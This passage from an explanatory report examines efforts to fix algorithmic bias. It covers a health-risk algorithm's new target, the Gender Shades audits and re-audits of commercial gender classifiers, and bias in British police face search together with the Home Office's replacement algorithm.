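This worked because medical records contained another measurement that was closer to what hospitals wanted to know. Amsterdam had no such alternative, because its only record of whether someone deserved an investigation was an earlier investigator's verdict. The new health target is not neutral either, because a chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. Patients with poor access to care may therefore still look healthier than they are.

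The 84% figure comes from stored records, much like the reassuring test that Amsterdam ran before its pilot. It measures how the new version would have ranked past patients, not whether more Black patients went on to receive care. In October 2019, New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the developer's parent company, and asked it to stop using the program unless it could show that the program did not discriminate. Obermeyer returned to the subject in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), a podcast episode about the health-care industry's progress. No published test appears to have followed patients at hospitals before and after a change of target.

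### The *Gender Shades* audits

Outsiders can test a repair without the developer's help if they can buy access to the system. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin tone. The programs misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

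In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies again with the same photographs. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), along with first tests of two other companies, Amazon and Kairos. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
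| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and each had at least halved its error rate for this group. Amazon and Kairos provide a rough comparison. If the whole industry had been improving at the same speed, their programs would probably have done about as well as the others, but they did worse. This suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to act. The evidence is limited because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, and they may have started with even higher error rates than the named companies.

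Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun collecting more data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. More varied photographs may well have produced most of the gain, but the audit can't separate their effect from that of the new classifier. To separate the two, Microsoft would have had to train the old classifier on the new data and publish the result.

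The second audit also reused the photographs from the first, so the companies knew what to aim for. A developer could improve on portraits of politicians without improving as much on blurred or badly lit pictures. IBM's results varied widely with the test conditions. In its own test on similar photographs, it had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women with its new version, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini later measured.

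### Face search in British policing

Finding one person among millions is much harder than guessing someone's gender. British police do this with the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software scores each stored face for similarity. It returns the faces that score above a threshold, which a trained operator and then an investigator are supposed to review. The *Summary* (2025), published that December by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reports around 25,000 searches a month.

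The summary describes how the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software then in use. When the right person was in the test database, the software found them in more than 99% of searches. The false positive identification rate is the proportion of searches that return a wrong face when the person is not in the database. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, this rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports the largest gap between Black and White women, with a rate almost 100 times as high for Black women at certain settings.

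Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold, so that the software returned only faces more similar to the suspect's. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned any possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.

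The fall to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the matches that disappeared would have sent investigators after the wrong person. To judge the trade-off, the police would need to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count how many were right. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned because of a wrong match.

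The delay also meant that people who could have pressed for a repair did not know about the bias. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the laboratory's final report dates from April 2025. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

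### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia, for a new national service. In the laboratory's test, it found the right person every time and returned no wrong faces for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. A 0% error rate in a test doesn't rule out occasional errors in use. For example, if the test had included 1,000 searches for people from one group, none of whom were in the database, an algorithm with a true error rate of 0.3% would still have had a 5% chance of making no errors.

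The result also depends on the threshold. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Jones (2026) explains that a chief constable sets it for all forces, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches. With the old software, the police lowered the threshold again to get more leads. They could face the same pressure with the new software if it returns few matches from poor security footage, and a threshold below the tested range might bring back some of the bias.

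In March 2026 Jones put the new system's budget at £26 million and said the police would test it operationally in the coming months, before any decision on a wider rollout. There appears to be no public confirmation that it had replaced the Cognitec software by late 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) says the police inspectorate reported that November that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that the old software was still in use at least during the inspection.

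The threshold probably hadn't gone back up either. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If matches were counted the same way as in the earlier figures, that share is higher than the 56% recorded before the stricter threshold.

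Until a replacement arrives, the main protection is human review, which the inspectors found unreliable. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one after too few further checks. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans that same month for a law on police face recognition and an independent body with power to enforce standards.

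Even if the new software proves fair in use, we will learn little from it about dataset repair. Idemia and Cognitec are separate companies whose products may differ in their training photographs, their network design and how they locate a face before comparing it. The Home Office chose Idemia in a competition that took account of test performance, so it was selecting a better product instead of correcting the fault in the old one. A customer may reasonably prefer to switch products, since it then doesn't have to find out why the first one was biased.

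The old product was also out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5, although Cognitec had since released version 5.9 with a newer algorithm. Between those versions, the company completely replaced its face detector. A newer Cognitec version might therefore have been less biased even if its training data had stayed the same. To measure the effect of the data, a supplier would have to train the same algorithm once on the old photographs and once on the repaired set, then run both versions on the same police searches, with thresholds set so that each finds the same number of true matches.
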